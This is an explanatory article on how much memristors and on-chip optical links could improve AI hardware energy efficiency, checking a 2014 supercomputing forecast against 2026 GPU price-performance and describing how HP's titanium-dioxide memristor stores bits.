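# Memristors and on-chip optical communication: how much they can improve AI hardware, and what that means for AI forecasts

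## Where a computer's energy goes, and what memristors and light could save

A memristor is an electronic component with two terminals whose resistance depends on the current or voltage previously applied to it. It keeps that resistance when the power is off, so it can serve as a memory. An optical link sends data as light through a glass fibre or a light guide on a chip, whereas most computers send it as an electrical signal in a copper wire. Engineers have worked on both for decades, and many have expected them to make computers for artificial intelligence (AI) ten or a hundred times more efficient. *AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap by thirty researchers from universities and companies, sets a goal of a thousandfold efficiency gain within ten years, partly through optical connections and computing inside memory.

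Memristors and on-chip optical communication are expected to save energy because today's computers spend a large part of theirs moving numbers around rather than calculating with them. How much a whole machine would save depends on how large that part is and on what happens to the rest of its energy use.

### Multiplying matrices and fetching weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adds up the products. A layer's weights can be arranged in a table, or matrix, so the whole layer multiplies that matrix by a list of inputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do most of their arithmetic this way. For every token (a word or a piece of one) that a simple model of this kind processes, each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition. That is two floating-point operations (FLOP)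 per weight, so a model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 billion FLOP per token.

Chip designers have found ways to do this one task with much less energy. In an ordinary processor, the addition itself takes only 0.03 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for 8-bit numbers on a 45-nanometre chip. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025), a talk on Google's AI processors, the TPUs, explains that most of the energy goes into the circuits that control the operation and fetch its inputs. To reduce this overhead, Google built a grid of 256 by 256 multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours. Each number is fetched once and used more than a hundred times, which cuts the overhead per operation more than tenfold. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI have similar matrix units.

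The processor also has to load the model's weights, which don't fit in the memory on its chip. This memory, called SRAM, is fast but bulky. A GPU typically has about a thousand times more DRAM outside the chip than SRAM on it, according to *Bio-inspired Learning and Decision-Making with Probabilistic In-Memory Computing Hardware* (Dalgaty, Kawasaki and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia's A100, a GPU from 2020, has 40 megabytes of shared on-chip cache and up to 80 gigabytes of DRAM. The 7 billion weights, at 16 bits each, fill 14 gigabytes, so the processor repeatedly reads some in from DRAM, uses them and overwrites them with the next ones.

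How much this matters depends on how many tokens the chip processes each time it fetches a weight. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, so each weight is fetched once for all of them. When it writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, and for a single user every new token requires a pass through all the weights. An A100 reads about 1.9 terabytes a second, so it can write at most about 140 tokens a second with the 14-gigabyte model, however fast its multipliers are. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, describe this writing phase, called decoding, as limited by memory. Between 2012 and 2022 the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold and their memory bandwidth 17-fold, and Ma and Patterson expect the gap to widen. Operators reduce the problem by batching, which means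 serving many users with each fetch, but a large batch needs more memory and makes each user wait longer.

### What it costs to move a bit

To send a bit along a wire, a circuit has to charge or discharge the wire, which takes more energy the longer the wire is. Smaller transistors need less energy to switch, but the energy to send a bit along a millimetre of wire hardly falls from one chip generation to the next. Shalf (2020) concluded in *The future of computing beyond Moore's Law* that moving two operands just 2 millimetres across a chip already takes more energy than the operation on them. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) compares 45-nanometre with 7-nanometre technology. The energy of a multiplication fell by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, that of an SRAM access by 1.3 to 2.4, and that of a given length of wire by less than 2. The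 energy of a DRAM access fell most, by a factor of 6.3, because manufacturers began to stack memory chips and place them right beside the processor, as high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This saving came from packaging and did not require a new kind of memory device.

Good recent energy figures exist for two GPUs, the A100 and its successor, the H100. They come from small test programs, published by Antepara and colleagues in 2025, that load one component of the chip at a time. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the A100 values to model the energy use of language models. Its predictions for A100s were within 3 to 7 percent of measured energy on average, which supports the values. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) lists the corresponding values for the H100.

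| Operation | Energy | Hardware | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit operation in a matrix unit | 0.70 pJ; 0.52 pJ | A100 (2020); H100 (2022) | Karfakis and colleagues; Vartziotis and colleagues |
| Reading on-chip memory next to the arithmetic units | 1.6 pJ per bit | A100 | Karfakis and colleagues |
| Reading the shared on-chip cache | 4.7 pJ per bit | A100 | Karfakis and colleagues |
| Reading off-chip memory (HBM), with the path across the processor | 13.1 pJ per bit; 11.7 pJ per bit | A100; H100 | Vartziotis and colleagues |
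| The HBM stack alone | about 3 pJ per bit | HBM4 (2026), from its power and bandwidth | Ma and Patterson |
| 2 mm of on-chip wire, two operands | more than one floating-point operation | 11 nm (2018) | Shalf |
| One hop between neighbours on an on-chip network | 0.02 pJ per bit | FlooNoC, an open-source design (2025) | Dalgaty and colleagues |
| Link between GPUs | 8 pJ per bit | Nvidia talk (2020) | Karfakis and colleagues |
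| Link and switch to memory in a separate unit | 10.5 pJ per bit | parts from 2023–2025 | Karfakis and colleagues |

Links between racks run over longer distances than the last two rows, and usually cost more per bit.

A weight has 16 bits, so fetching one from the A100's off-chip memory takes about 210 picojoules, 150 times the 1.4 picojoules needed to multiply and add with it. The two energies are equal only when about 150 tokens share each fetch. For the 7-billion-weight model and a single user, memory takes roughly 1.5 joules per token and arithmetic takes 0.01. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) gives 2.24 joules for fetching the same number of weights, because it assumes 20 picojoules per bit for LPDDR5, a low-power DRAM. That assumption looks high, since Karfakis and colleagues put a newer version of this memory at 5 picojoules per bit, not counting the energy used by the link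 and the path across the processor.

Karfakis and colleagues assign only 4.6 of the 13.1 picojoules to the DRAM and its connection to the processor. The other 8.5 are overhead on the processor chip, which a better memory chip or a better link at the edge of the processor wouldn't reduce. Even if the DRAM and its connection used no energy, an off-chip read on an A100 would still take about two thirds of its present energy.

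### Which part of the bill each technology reduces

Memristors are a type of non-volatile memory, which holds data without power. DRAM stores a bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite it every few milliseconds, and SRAM draws power for as long as it holds data. Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, expect non-volatile memories to eliminate this refresh and standby energy. They also expect more bits in the same area, because one device can hold several levels of resistance, though the versions on sale today mostly store a single bit. Neither advantage does much to reduce the energy spent moving data, because every weight still has to travel to the processor if a memristor chip merely replaces a DRAM chip. In-memory computing could save more. A grid of memristors multiplies inputs by weights where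 the weights are stored, which could save the energy of fetching them, including the 8.5 picojoules of on-chip overhead. But the chip then needs converters between digital numbers and analog signals, and it has to cope with noise that Dalgaty and colleagues call unavoidable in analog storage and computation.

In an optical link, a modulator imprints the data on a beam of light and a detector at the far end turns the light back into an electrical signal. Light loses little over the distances inside a data centre, so nearly all the energy is used at the two ends and the energy per bit hardly depends on length. Light therefore has an advantage on long links but may have none on short ones. It reduces the energy used for communication and can carry traffic between processor and memory, but it does not reduce the energy used by the memory cells or the arithmetic. *AI-on-Chip Systems*, an article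 on a Springer Nature community site, lists energy uses that offset the savings: conversion at every crossing between electronics and light, and small heaters that hold some optical parts at a steady temperature, because a shift of a tenth of a degree can detune them. It adds that no commercial optical memory comes close to SRAM or DRAM, so weights sent as light must still be converted from electronic form and back. Shalf, who favours optical links, warns that swapping them one for one into an existing design will not bring system-wide gains.

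### What "a hundred times better" can mean

Energy efficiency is the work a machine does per joule, such as FLOP per joule. It can also be expressed as the inverse, energy per operation or per bit. Speed is work per second. Bandwidth is the data a link or memory delivers per second, and latency is the delay before the data arrives. Price-performance is work per dollar. A technology can do very well on one measure and badly on another, and announcements are not always clear about which one they describe.

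Efficiency and speed have a simple connection where power is the limit. Speed then equals the available power times the operations per joule, as Froening (2026) put it in a talk on AI hardware. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply can turn a doubled efficiency into doubled speed, provided it can pay for twice the hardware. For single chips the connection is loose. Katti and colleagues compare Intel's Loihi 2, a chip modelled loosely on nerve cells, with the H100. Loihi 2 manages 15 trillion operations per second for each watt and the H100 5.65 trillion, so it is 2.7 times as efficient. The H100 is more than a hundred times as fast, since it draws 700 watts to Loihi's 2.3. (The two chips also do not perform the same kind of operation, which makes even the 2.7 doubtful.)

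A processor calculates and fetches data at the same time, so the slower activity sets the running time, but every activity adds to the energy used. Karfakis and colleagues found A100 runs whose running times were within 10 percent of each other but whose energy use differed by a factor of up to 6.6. We therefore can't infer an energy saving from a speedup. Dalgaty and colleagues, for example, simulated an analog in-memory processor and report that it runs a certain probabilistic model over 1,000 times faster than present hardware, but they give no energy figures. The speedup was also that large in only one of their two test programs, which ran about 2,000 times faster than on an A100. The other ran about 18 times faster, taking 788 microseconds instead of 14 milliseconds.

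Shalf overstates the bandwidth advantage of optical fibre. He compares a copper wire carrying 54 gigabits a second with a fibre carrying 1 to 10 terabits a second and calls the difference five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000. His figures give a factor of about 20 to 190. They also measure capacity per strand, so they don't show how much energy each bit takes. For decoding, more bandwidth between chips may be the wrong goal, since the messages are small and frequent, and Ma and Patterson argue that latency matters more.

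Buyers care most about price, which can get worse even as other measures improve. Ma and Patterson report that the price of HBM per unit of bandwidth rose 1.35-fold between 2023 and 2025, while that of ordinary DRAM fell by more than half from 2022 to 2025. They also propose stacks of flash memory, which would offer about ten times the capacity of HBM at the same reading speed, for up to twice the power. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether a system is short of capacity or power.

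A large gain in energy efficiency may lower the total cost of computing only slightly. Suppose, using invented but realistic figures, that a 700-watt processor costs $25,000 and runs for four years on electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. It uses about 24,500 kilowatt-hours, costing roughly $2,000. A hundredfold gain in energy efficiency, with everything else unchanged, would lower the total cost by 7 percent. The gain would be worth much more to an owner who cannot get a larger power connection at any price, which is now common for data centres. Chen and colleagues add another measure, "intelligence per joule", meaning useful results per unit of energy. Better software and better hardware both raise it, so a thousandfold gain on this measure is a poor guide to how much chips alone must improve.

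### From the gain of a part to the gain of the machine

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a machine uses 25 units of energy on arithmetic, 50 on memory traffic and 25 on communication. If a new memory cuts the energy used by memory traffic from 50 units to 5, the total falls from 100 to 55, and the machine becomes 1.8 times as efficient. A tenfold cut in communication energy alone lowers the total to 77.5 units, making the machine 1.3 times as efficient. Both cuts together lower it to 32.5 units, making the machine 3.1 times as efficient.

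Each tenfold gain applies to a separate share of the energy, so the two don't multiply into a hundredfold gain, as they would if they acted one after another on the same energy. Larger savings add little. Cutting the energy for both memory and communication a hundredfold leaves 25.75 units, a 3.9-fold gain. Even if both used no energy, the machine would still use 25 units on arithmetic, which limits the gain to fourfold.

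In general, let s₁, s₂ and so on be the shares of the original energy, which add up to 1, and let g₁, g₂ and so on be the factors by which each part improves. The gain of the whole is

G = 1 / (s₁/g₁ + s₂/g₂ + …).

Parts that stay the same have g = 1. This formula is known as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who made a similar argument about the speed of parallel computers in 1967. If only one part improves, the gain cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). A tenfold gain for the machine from better memory alone would therefore require memory to use at least 90 percent of the energy today, and a hundredfold gain would require at least 99 percent. The energy used by any new parts, such as converters, adds a term to the bracket and lowers the gain.

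The shares of energy used by memory and arithmetic vary with the workload, and few people have measured them directly. Chen and colleagues state that AI hardware now uses more energy on moving data than on computing, but they don't give a split. One can roughly estimate the share of off-chip memory from a comparison by Karfakis and colleagues, who modelled serving a large language model on A100-class GPUs with different kinds of memory. With small batches, all versions ran at the same speed and moved the same data, and only the energy per bit differed. HBM at 13.1 picojoules per bit yielded 12 to 15 percent more tokens per joule than a cheaper memory at 18.5. If an extra 5.4 picojoules per bit raises total energy by that much, the original 13.1 must account for about a third of the total with HBM.

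A third is far less than one would expect given that fetching a weight takes 150 times as much energy as using it. The remainder includes the energy used by on-chip memory, the GPU's idle power, and wasted arithmetic. Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size, so when a small batch does not fill a block, the GPU pads it with zeros and multiplies those too. In one series of small-batch runs on an A100, Karfakis and colleagues found that the GPU performed up to 64 times as many operations as the task needed, and that the padding took up to a fifth of the energy the chip used beyond its idle draw.

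If off-chip memory uses one third of a GPU's energy, a tenfold saving there makes the GPU about 1.4 times as efficient. The gain for a whole data centre is smaller because other equipment also uses energy. *TokenPowerBench* (2025), a set of tools for measuring the power use of language models, attributes over 60 percent of the total energy to the GPUs, and *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) puts AI processors at 50 to 70 percent of a data centre's power. If GPUs use 60 percent and the rest is unchanged, the data centre becomes about 1.2 times as efficient.

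The formula assumes that operators run the new machine the way they ran the old one, which can make it too pessimistic. In the same comparison of memories, the cheaper kind held 128 gigabytes per GPU, against 40 for HBM. Where users accepted slower answers, the extra capacity allowed larger batches, so each fetch served more users. The GPU then produced up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule, even though reading each bit took 1.4 times as much energy. This suggests that memristors' density could matter as much as their energy per bit.

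Redesigning the processor can help too. Karfakis and colleagues also modelled an A100-sized chip with DRAM stacked directly on it, so that reading the DRAM takes little energy, but with no improvement in the arithmetic circuits. In decoding, the best design had no large shared cache and ran 1.85 times as fast as the standard A100, under a power limit of 250 watts instead of 400. In training, where the chip reuses each weight many times, the same change made it 1.17 times as fast.

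## A 2014 forecast of ten separate 10-to-100-fold gains, and how it stands in 2026

In 2014 the engineer Erik DeBenedictis estimated that memristors, optical links and eight other kinds of advance could together bring larger gains than the chip industry had achieved since 1965. DeBenedictis worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, and since 2005 had been a member of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which produced the industry's joint forecast. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing*, Muehlhauser (2014) interviewed him for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, and asked what might stop Moore's law. Muehlhauser used the term for the growth of computations per dollar, though it originally described the number of components on a chip.

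DeBenedictis answered that smaller transistors would yield a gain of about 10¹² between 1965 and 2020. After that he saw ten classes of advance, each worth "maybe 10-100x":

1. more efficient versions of the standard computer design, in which memory and processor are separate
2. more parallelism, at the price of harder programming
3. software that runs more efficiently, such as compilers that let ordinary programs use a GPU
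4. algorithms that solve a problem in fewer steps
5. accelerators, meaning GPUs and newer kinds of specialised chip
6. further shrinking, and stacking in the third dimension to save communication energy
7. optical interconnect
8. devices that behave differently from transistors, such as memristors and analog components
9. better logic gates, which might run at lower voltage or eventually be reversible (able to compute without erasing information)
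10. other models of computation, such as chips modelled on nerve cells

He added a warning to the seventh item: optics is "often oversold".

A gain of 10 to 100 times is one to two orders of magnitude, so he took one and a half as the average. Ten such gains multiply to fifteen orders of magnitude, a factor of 10¹⁵, compared with twelve over the whole run of Moore's law. Even if two of the ten yielded nothing, the other eight would still give twelve orders of magnitude. He therefore did not expect a general halt soon, though he expected progress to cost more and thought that particular applications could reach a limit.

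### Which gains multiply

The sum is right only if all ten gains multiply, and some of them do. If a better algorithm needs a tenth of the operations and a better chip uses a tenth of the energy per operation, the task takes a hundredth of the energy. A lower voltage also combines well with most of the other gains, because it cuts the energy used by both gates and wires.

But several items save the same energy. Stacking shortens the wires, optical links replace some of them, and memristor arrays and neuromorphic chips keep data near where the machine uses it. DeBenedictis put the wires' share of a computer's energy at 75 to 90 percent. At the higher figure, a 30-fold cut in wire energy from stacking would make the whole machine 7.7 times as efficient. If optical links then cut the remaining wire energy another 30-fold, the total gain would rise only to 9.9. Counted separately, as on the list,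 these two items would give a factor of about 1,000, but even wires that used no energy would give only a factor of 10.

Some of the other entries describe parts of the same machine. A compiler that lets ordinary programs run on a GPU is of little use without the GPU, and a memristor may be a component of a neuromorphic chip. Parallelism alone doesn't make computing cheaper, since twice as many processors cost about twice as much.

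The listed gains are also in efficiency, while the sum is in computations per dollar. DeBenedictis estimated that a computer's lifetime electricity cost about as much as the computer. If so, eliminating electricity use without changing the computer's price or speed would only double the computations per dollar. The remaining orders of magnitude would have to come from cheaper manufacturing, faster hardware for the same money, or software.

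### What he expected by 2030

When Muehlhauser asked for forecasts with a date, DeBenedictis was much more cautious. His starting point was Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It performed 17.5 quadrillion operations per second on LINPACK, a standard test that solves linear equations with 64-bit numbers, and he put its cost at $97 million. This comes to 181 million operations per second per dollar. (All the figures for price-performance below are likewise speed per dollar of purchase price, without electricity.)

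He expected a 25-fold gain from better circuits. A logic operation, including its wires, then took about 50,000 kT, where kT is the typical energy of random heat motion, 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. He expected this to fall to 10,000 kT within ten years and, with some new approach, to 2,000 kT by 2030. If the gain carried over to price, a top supercomputer would deliver 4.5 billion operations per second per dollar. Better architecture might multiply that by 4, for a total gain of 100-fold, or 18 billion operations per second per dollar. He called the 25-fold figure "really disappointing", because people used to Moore's law would expect ten doublings in fifteen years, a factor of 1,024.

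He thought a gain of 1,000 times or more was possible for machines built to run artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as versatile as a person. A 1,000-fold gain would give 181 billion. He thought it could come from either "specialized CMOS, like a GPU with special data types and data layout", where CMOS is ordinary transistor technology, or a nerve-like design with a new device such as the memristor.

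The baseline is somewhat too favourable to 2014, so any gain measured from it comes out too small. HotHardware's *Cray to Upgrade Its XT5 “Jaguar” Supercomputer at ORNL* describes the $97 million contract as an upgrade of an existing machine, so a new Titan would have cost more. The prices also ignore inflation.

### Price and speed in 2026

Nvidia's newest AI system is the Vera Rubin NVL72, a cabinet ("rack") with 72 Rubin GPUs. The investment bank Morgan Stanley estimates that large cloud companies pay $7.8 million for a rack, including $55,000 for each GPU, against about $4 million for a rack of the previous model, the GB300 (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million*). Nvidia gives the Rubin rack's peak speed at 8 bits as 1,260 quadrillion operations per second. Dividing that by the rack's price gives 162 billion operations per second per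 dollar, 890 times Titan's figure. The table repeats this calculation for other precisions, for a GPU alone, and for the GB300.

| Precision | GB300 rack, $4 million | Rubin rack, $7.8 million | Rubin GPU alone, $55,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 0.025 (0.14×) | 0.31 (1.7×) | 0.60 (3.3×) |
| 64-bit, multiplying matrices | 0.025 (0.14×) | 1.8 (10×) | 3.6 (20×) |
| 16-bit | 45 (250×) | 37 (200×) | 73 (400×) |
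| 8-bit | 90 (500×) | 162 (890×) | 318 (1,760×) |
| 4-bit | 270 (1,490×) | 323 (1,790×) | 636 (3,520×) |

The numbers are billions of operations per second per dollar, with multiples of the 2014 baseline in brackets. They leave out sparsity, a method of skipping zeros that raises the advertised speeds. Nvidia's 8- and 16-bit figures for the GB300 appear to include it, so the values here are half of Nvidia's. The speed of the Rubin system on 64-bit matrices comes from Wccftech.

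At 4 bits, the Rubin rack already exceeds the 181 billion that DeBenedictis expected for AI machines in 2030. At 8 bits it falls 11 percent short, and at 16 bits it reaches a fifth of that figure. He didn't specify a precision for AI machines, but he contrasted the 64-bit arithmetic of supercomputers with the cruder signals of nerve cells and expected special data types. The 4- and 8-bit figures are therefore a fair test, by which his forecast was about right and came true roughly four years early.

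The price estimates are uncertain and leave out some costs. Zafar's *Bernstein Warns NVIDIA’s Vera Rubin Racks Will Hit $9.1 Million* reports that Bernstein, another bank, expects a Rubin rack to cost $9.1 million, which would lower the rack's figures by 14 percent. Installation costs extra, and Wing VC's *How Much Does an NVIDIA NVL72 Cost?* puts a working rack of the GB300's generation nearer to $5.7 million. The speeds are theoretical peaks, whereas Titan's was measured. On the other hand, the prices include Nvidia's large profit margin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates what Google pays its manufacturing partners for its own TPU v6e chip. At that cost, a dollar buys about 450 billion 8-bit operations per second, 40 percent more than with the bare Rubin GPU.

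DeBenedictis's forecasts of 25- and 100-fold gains for the top supercomputers look harder to reach. At 64 bits, the Rubin rack performs only 1.7 times as many operations per second per dollar as Titan, or 10 times as many on matrix multiplication, which makes up most of LINPACK. The GB300 performs about one-seventh as many as Titan. AI has little use for 64-bit numbers, and Nvidia has reduced the space on its chips for them. El Capitan, an American supercomputer built for science, is a better comparison. It reached 1.809 quintillion operations per second on LINPACK, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). Its contract price was about $600 million, so it performs 3 billion operations per second per dollar, 17 times as many as Titan. The gain in energy efficiency is larger. El Capitan runs on 29.7 megawatts and Titan needed about 8.2, so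 El Capitan performs 28 times as many operations per joule.

### Where the gain came from

The clearest evidence on precision comes from Lux, a new supercomputer at Oak Ridge. It can perform 317 quadrillion operations per second at 64 bits, 20 quintillion at 8 bits and 40 quintillion at 4 bits, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (2026). The hardware and its price are the same in each case, so an 8-bit operation is 63 times cheaper than a 64-bit one, and a 4-bit operation is 126 times cheaper.

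In *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (2024), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, compares the K20X, a GPU of Titan's generation, with the B200 of 2024. Peak speed for running neural networks rose from about 4 trillion to 20,000 trillion operations per second, a factor of 5,000. Dally divides this gain as follows.

| Cause | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers, from 32 bits to 4 | 32 | 1.5 |
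| Instructions that do more work at once, chiefly in matrix units | 12.5 | 1.1 |
| Smaller transistors, from "28 nanometres" to "4 nanometres" | 3 | 0.5 |
| Sparsity | 2 | 0.3 |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU instead of one | 2 | 0.3 |

Shorter numbers save so much because a multiplier has to combine every bit of one number with every bit of the other. Halving the length therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication about fourfold, as Dally explained in a lecture, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026). To keep enough accuracy with 4 bits, Nvidia's format gives every group of 16 numbers a shared 8-bit scale factor, so each number takes up 4.5 bits. The saving from shorter numbers is the largest item in the table, and it alone provides the one and a half orders of magnitude that DeBenedictis assumed for an average entry. His list has no separate entry for it, although he mentioned special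 data types later in the interview. Designers cannot repeat this saving many times. Dally expects further savings below 4 bits but says they will be harder to get.

Matrix units, such as those in Google's TPUs, do more arithmetic per instruction, so each operation needs less energy for control. On a 45-nanometre chip, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a 16-bit multiplication with an addition takes 1.5, for a total of nearly 16 picojoules per operation. One matrix instruction performs 128 operations for 110 picojoules and needs the same 30 for control, or 1.1 picojoules per operation.

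Smaller transistors contributed surprisingly little. The names of the manufacturing processes suggest a sevenfold reduction in size, but Dally estimates that smaller transistors improved performance per watt threefold. Jouppi and colleagues report a similarly small fall in the energy used per multiplication. Still, Dally's method probably understates the transistors' contribution, because matrix units take up space, and Nvidia could not have fitted all those multipliers into a GPU without shrinking the transistors. The Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, according to Hashrate Index, against 7.1 billion in the K20X.

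Dally's factors are also approximate. Without the second piece of silicon they multiply to 2,400, while he gives the gain in energy efficiency as 1,250. They are also for speed per chip, not per dollar. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the launch price of Nvidia's fastest GPUs rose by 22.7 percent a year between 2007 and 2025. At that rate, the price rises nearly 12-fold in twelve years, which would reduce Dally's 5,000-fold gain to about 430-fold per dollar.

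The growth rate of price-performance depends on whether one counts the switch to numbers with fewer bits as progress. Del Sozzo and colleagues keep the precision fixed. They object to "Huang's law", a popular measure named after Nvidia's chief executive, because it switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers, which nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Their figures imply that 16-bit speed per dollar grew by about 37 percent a year, though they use 32-bit speed for hardware before 2016, which had no 16-bit units. Epoch AI's older *Trends in machine learning hardware* estimated nearly the same rate, a doubling every 2.1 years.

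Epoch AI has since tried a compromise that multiplies the number of operations by their length in bits, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. On this measure, the average AI chip sold gave 49 percent more performance per dollar each year from 2023 to 2025. The same correction shrinks the Rubin rack's advantage over Titan from 890 times at 8 bits and 1,790 times at 4 bits to about 110 times in both cases. The roughly hundredfold gain that remains after this simple correction comes mainly from matrix units, more and smaller transistors, and the decision to use the chip's area for AI.

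None of these gains came from memristors. The Rubin rack stores its data in DRAM, SRAM and flash memory. The gains didn't come from optical links either, at least inside the rack, where Lockwood counts 5,000 copper cables totaling two miles. Light carries data between racks, and Nvidia now builds optical parts into its Ethernet switches, but the speeds in the table don't depend on those links. The gains came from accelerators, the fifth item on DeBenedictis's list, and from the parallelism and software needed to use them. Better algorithms also brought gains. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI benchmarks has fallen five- to tenfold a year, far more than hardware alone can explain.

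DeBenedictis was also right that it would be much easier to build a fast machine for programs limited by arithmetic than for programs limited by memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew by only 5.6 percent a year, compared with 37 percent for 16-bit arithmetic. Decoding for a single user depends on that bandwidth, so it has improved much less than peak speeds have.

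### Memristors in a 2011 discussion of fast minds

Three years before the interview, readers of LessWrong, a forum about AI and rationality, debated whether new hardware could run an artificial mind far faster than a human one. One of them asked why memristors, if they made computers so powerful, had no other uses. Jacob Cannell, who had proposed the idea, replied that memristors were not crucial to it and would run at the same gigahertz speeds as other electronics. He thought the speed would come from silicon circuits laid out like the brain's cortex, with memory and computation in the same place. Silicon switches about a million times faster than nerve cells.

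Cannell objected to GPUs because they can reach only about 100 bytes in every billion of their memory per clock cycle. This has not improved. A Rubin GPU reads 19.2 terabytes a second from 288 gigabytes of memory, or about 33 bytes in every billion per cycle at an assumed clock rate of 2 gigahertz. Yet GPUs became the hardware of the AI boom, because developers found models that suit them and operators batch many requests together. Twelve years after the exchange, Cannell wrote that memristors had been "overhyped and crashed", though they might still become useful. He had been right that the layout of the machine would matter more than the device, but a different layout succeeded.

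### Clock rates that never came

DeBenedictis also used the interview to check his own industry's record. The roadmap had long projected the clock rate of processors, the number of steps a chip takes per second. The 2003 edition projected 22.9 gigahertz for 2013 and 33.4 for 2015, and the 2005 edition projected 28.4 for 2014. In 2014 he found that processors on sale ran at 4.0 gigahertz, so both editions were too high by a factor of about seven. The 2007 edition lowered its projection for 2014 to 7.9 gigahertz, about twice the real value. Earlier projections were also too high. The 2001 edition, which Kahng (2002) reproduces, projected 6.7 gigahertz for 2007.

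The industry's experts agreed on these numbers. ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) describes how international working groups repeatedly reviewed them, and adds that companies often treated the results as targets to reach ahead of schedule. But the experts were wrong about heat. Engineers kept making transistors smaller, but the power of each transistor fell more slowly than its area, so a chip at the projected clock rates would have run too hot. The 2007 edition assumed a limit of 200 watts per chip. By then manufacturers had turned to putting several processors on one chip.

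Muehlhauser objected that the industry had seen the power problem coming for years and had discussed it in its own roadmaps. If so, the clock-rate table is even stronger evidence against taking such projections at face value, because the experts knew of the obstacle and still left it out of the numbers. Computations per dollar still kept rising, through parallelism. An expert can therefore be badly wrong about one component and roughly right about the total, as DeBenedictis was with AI machines.

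Roadmaps have kept slipping since. In *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a forecaster reviews predictions made in 2021 about how much AI hardware could still improve. In 2021, the successor to the ITRS forecast wires with a half-pitch (half the distance from one wire to the next) of 8 nanometres for 2028, and it now forecasts them for 2033. The many new non-volatile memories of 2021 have "all gone quiet", and optics is advancing slowly. The forecaster writes that "Novel nanotechnologies just have a really, really bad base rate", and admits overestimating how much it helps to have ten possible solutions to one problem.

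## HP's memristor and the computer planned around it

In the same year as DeBenedictis's forecast, Hewlett-Packard (HP) announced The Machine, a computer that would depend on memristors and optical links, two of the ten items on his list. HP assigned about three quarters of its research staff to the project. The prototypes HP showed in 2016 and 2017 had the optical links but no memristors.

### From Chua's theory to a working device

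The idea of the memristor comes from Leon Chua, an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley. Circuit theory deals with four quantities: voltage, current, charge and magnetic flux. These form six pairs, and in 1971 engineers had equations for only five of them (Hayes, 2011, *The Memristor*). Two of these equations define charge and flux, and the other three describe the resistor, the capacitor and the inductor. No equation linked charge directly to flux, so Chua proposed a fourth component, the memristor, to link them.

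In this theory, charge and flux are running totals. Charge adds up all the current that has passed through the component, and flux adds up the voltage over time, so the component need not contain a magnet. The equation then resembles Ohm's law:

v = M(q) · i

Here v is the voltage, i is the current, and M(q) is a resistance that depends on q, the charge that has passed so far. Charge flowing one way lowers the resistance and charge flowing the other way raises it. When the current stops, the resistance stays the same. Chua had no device that behaved like this.

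Stanley Williams's group at HP discovered its memristor by accident while trying to replace silicon transistors with organic molecules. The group had made molecular switches that worked erratically. According to MIT Technology Review (2015), it took them years to realise that the molecules were irrelevant and that the switching came from a layer of titanium they had used as glue. Williams (2008) dates the two equations that explained the effect to 20 August 2006, and HP announced its memristor in *Nature* in 2008.

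### How moving oxygen vacancies store a bit

Chemistry World's *Titanium oxide film ends four-decade quest for basic circuit component* describes the device as a film of titanium dioxide 5 nanometres thick between two platinum electrodes. Pure titanium dioxide is an insulator, but HP left some of the oxygen atoms out of one layer of the film. Each gap, called a vacancy, frees electrons that can carry a current, so this layer conducts well. The current crosses both layers, and the total resistance depends on where the boundary between them lies.

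The boundary can move because each vacancy has a positive charge. A positive voltage on the electrode next to the conducting layer pushes vacancies into the insulating layer, so the conducting layer grows thicker and the resistance falls. A negative voltage pulls the vacancies back, and the resistance rises. Without a voltage the vacancies stay where they are, because they can move only if atoms in the crystal change places.

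HP's simplified model puts this into numbers. Let x be the fraction of the film that conducts, R_on the resistance of a fully conducting film, and R_off that of a fully insulating one. The total resistance is

R = R_on · x + R_off · (1 − x).

The vacancies drift at a speed proportional to the electric field in the conducting layer, and the field is proportional to the current. A charge q passing through the film therefore increases x by μ · R_on · q / D², where D is the thickness of the film and μ measures how easily the vacancies move. The resistance depends on the charge, as in Chua's equation. Because the change in x is inversely proportional to D², a film ten times thinner needs only a hundredth of the charge for the same change. The effect is strong in a film a few nanometres thick and negligible in a thick one.

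The memory stores a bit as a device's resistance, with low resistance for one binary value and high resistance for the other. It writes the bit with a strong pulse, whose direction determines the value. It reads the bit by applying a pulse too weak or too short to move the vacancies noticeably and measuring the current.

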